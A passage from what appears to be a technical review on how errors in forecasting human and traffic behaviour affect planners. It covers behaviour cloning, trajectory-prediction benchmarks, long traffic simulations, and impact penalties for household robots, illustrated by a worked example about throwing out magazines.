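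The exponential result applies to clones that respond smoothly and add at most a fixed kind of randomness. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew much less when the clone chose several actions at a time (action chunking). Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports both remedies, but notes that ordinary training only confirms that a clone matches the expert near the recorded paths. A planner that tests unusual actions will often simulate people in situations away from those paths.

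### Forecast accuracy and driving performance

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found no link between more accurate forecasts and better driving when accuracy was measured in the usual way, on recorded traffic. We would expect a link if forecasting errors were the main obstacle to good plans. The researchers tested eight forecasting methods with two planners in a simulator, using 50 scenarios for each combination, and scored the driving by averaging safety, speed and smoothness.

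The likely reason is the same kind of shift that Binny and Dixit measured. A forecast changes how the car drives, and the drivers around it react to that change, but drivers in a recording don't. When Tran and colleagues measured forecast accuracy during the simulated drives instead, it tracked driving performance much more closely. They attribute 77% of the original mismatch to this effect with one planner and 70% with the other.

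Slow forecasts also hurt. In a separate test, Tran and colleagues varied how much time the more sophisticated planner had for each decision:

| Forecasting method | Time per forecast | Score in real time | Score with 10 times as long | Score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
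| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (a transformer network) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |

In real time, the constant-velocity model did best because it let the planner consider more possibilities before it had to act. When the planner had 30 times as long, three of the four methods scored within 0.02 of each other. This was a small study in a simulator with perfect perception, and newer networks on faster computers might do better. But it weakens the case for choosing a behaviour model by its average error on recordings. It is also consistent with the nuPlan result, where removing the forecasts lowered the rule-based planner's score by only six points.

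### Traffic simulations lasting a minute or more

Traffic researchers have recently begun to test much longer rollouts, in which the model controls every vehicle and receives no corrections. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) compares SUMO, a rule-based simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, with simulators learned from data. The first column of results gives the average distance between simulated and real vehicles over eight seconds, using the closest of many attempts. The other columns cover 60-second simulations.

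| Simulator | Distance from real paths, 8 s | Collision rate, 60 s | Off-road rate, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (learned, 8 million parameters) | 1.54 m | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 (learned) | 1.88 m | 25.1% | 15.3% |
| SUMO (rules) | 5.83 m | 0.5% | 0.7% |

SUMO was by far the worst at predicting where each vehicle would go, yet its traffic stayed orderly for a minute. TrafficBots predicted much better over eight seconds, but its traffic then became disorderly. In one of its simulations, a car left the road after 30 seconds, and by 50 seconds its path had no relation to the road layout.

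This is good evidence that short-term accuracy doesn't guarantee long-term stability. It is weaker evidence that simple rules forecast well, because SUMO's cars follow a built-in network of lanes. A simulator can keep cars on the road without correctly predicting how many will turn left. SUMO also can't represent much of what pedestrians do, such as jaywalking, and places like living rooms have no lanes to constrain how people move.

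Long simulations also have to include people who weren't there at the start. *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation* (2025) reports that simulating only the original vehicles leads to unrealistic scenes, since they drive away and no new ones replace them. A household robot would have a similar problem if it forecast only the actions of people already in the house and left out visitors who arrive later.

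In *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026) ran 31-second simulations in which vehicles enter and leave. After a while, no simulated car corresponds to a particular real one, so they compared each stretch of simulated traffic with similar stretches of real traffic. Their simulator had the best overall score of the four they tested, but two that never add vehicles scored higher for realistic behaviour. Xiao and colleagues suggest those two had an unfair advantage, because vehicles on emptier roads have fewer chances to collide.

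Skipping the intermediate steps can reduce the build-up of errors. *FlowSim* (2026) compared step-by-step simulation with predicting each later moment directly from a real observation. The step-by-step error rose from 0.38 to 0.58 metres by the fourth step, while the direct error stayed between 0.49 and 0.52, so direct prediction was worse at first and better later. The direct predictions also used a description of conditions at the later moment, which a planner would have to supply for itself.

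### Damage that later observations can't undo

Re-planning limits forecasting errors only while the planner can still change the outcome. For example, a robot that has thrown away someone's letters can't use anything it learns afterwards to get them back.

Impact penalties are meant to prevent this kind of damage, so they depend on forecasts that are right before the robot acts. Those forecasts also extend far into the future. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996, which makes the highest possible value 250. Their planner had a perfect model. If it had had a 1% forecasting error, Lobel and Parr's bound would have allowed each value that the penalty compares to be off by as much as 178.

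Suppose a robot earns 5 points for clearing a shelf that holds a box of old magazines. If it throws the magazines out, it loses 10 points times the probability that they would otherwise still exist in 100 days. In the robot's model, the owner has a 1% chance of throwing them out herself on any day, but the true chance is 0.5%.

| | Robot's model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per day that she throws them out | 1% | 0.5% |
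| Chance that they survive 100 days | 37% | 61% |
| Penalty for throwing them out | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Best choice | Throw them out | Leave them |

A daily error of half a percentage point has grown to 24 points, enough to reverse the decision. If the robot had put the box in the loft instead, it could bring the box down when she asked, and the same error would hardly matter.

Some errors cancel because the penalty compares two rollouts that use the same behaviour model. If the model predicts in both rollouts that the owner will come home at six, but she comes home at five, the difference between the rollouts may be unaffected. The error about the magazines doesn't cancel, because her decision matters only in the rollout where the robot leaves them alone.

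### Exact trajectories and expected values

Schimpf and Fluri claim that nobody can compute long rollouts properly. This is true of exact trajectories, since no realistic behaviour model will predict every step a family takes in a day. But a planner usually needs an expected value, such as the chance that a vase is intact in the evening, and that can be much easier to forecast.

Suppose a woman moves between her kitchen and her study. Each hour, she leaves with probability 0.3 if she is in the kitchen and 0.1 if she is in the study. The robot's model uses 0.33 instead of 0.3. It has almost no chance of predicting her location correctly for 100 hours in a row, but it predicts that she will spend 23% of her time in the kitchen in the long run, close to the true 25%. Lobel and Parr's calculation would allow the forecast and true probabilities to overlap by as little as 5% after 100 hours, but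 here they overlap by 98%. Each time she changes rooms, her earlier location stops mattering, so old errors fade instead of building up. Ross and colleagues describe the same condition for imitation, where mistakes do little harm if their effects soon fade.

Running more rollouts won't remove the remaining error. A million rollouts would give a very precise estimate of 23%, which would still be wrong. Errors also don't fade when an event is permanent. The magazines can't come back once they leave the house, so each day's error adds to the errors from earlier days.

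The traffic results are consistent with both halves of this argument. SUMO kept its collision rate low for a minute without predicting individual paths, while even TrafficBots' averages were badly wrong. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) lets a learned model control the traffic at junctions for 4,000 seconds, a little over an hour. The paper uses simulated traffic as the reference for this test, partly because a real recording shows only one way events could have gone.

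A designer could check a household model's expected values without matching any trajectories. If the model gives many different objects a 37% chance of surviving 100 days, about 37% of them should survive. But each result would take 100 days, and the robot would have to leave the objects alone throughout.
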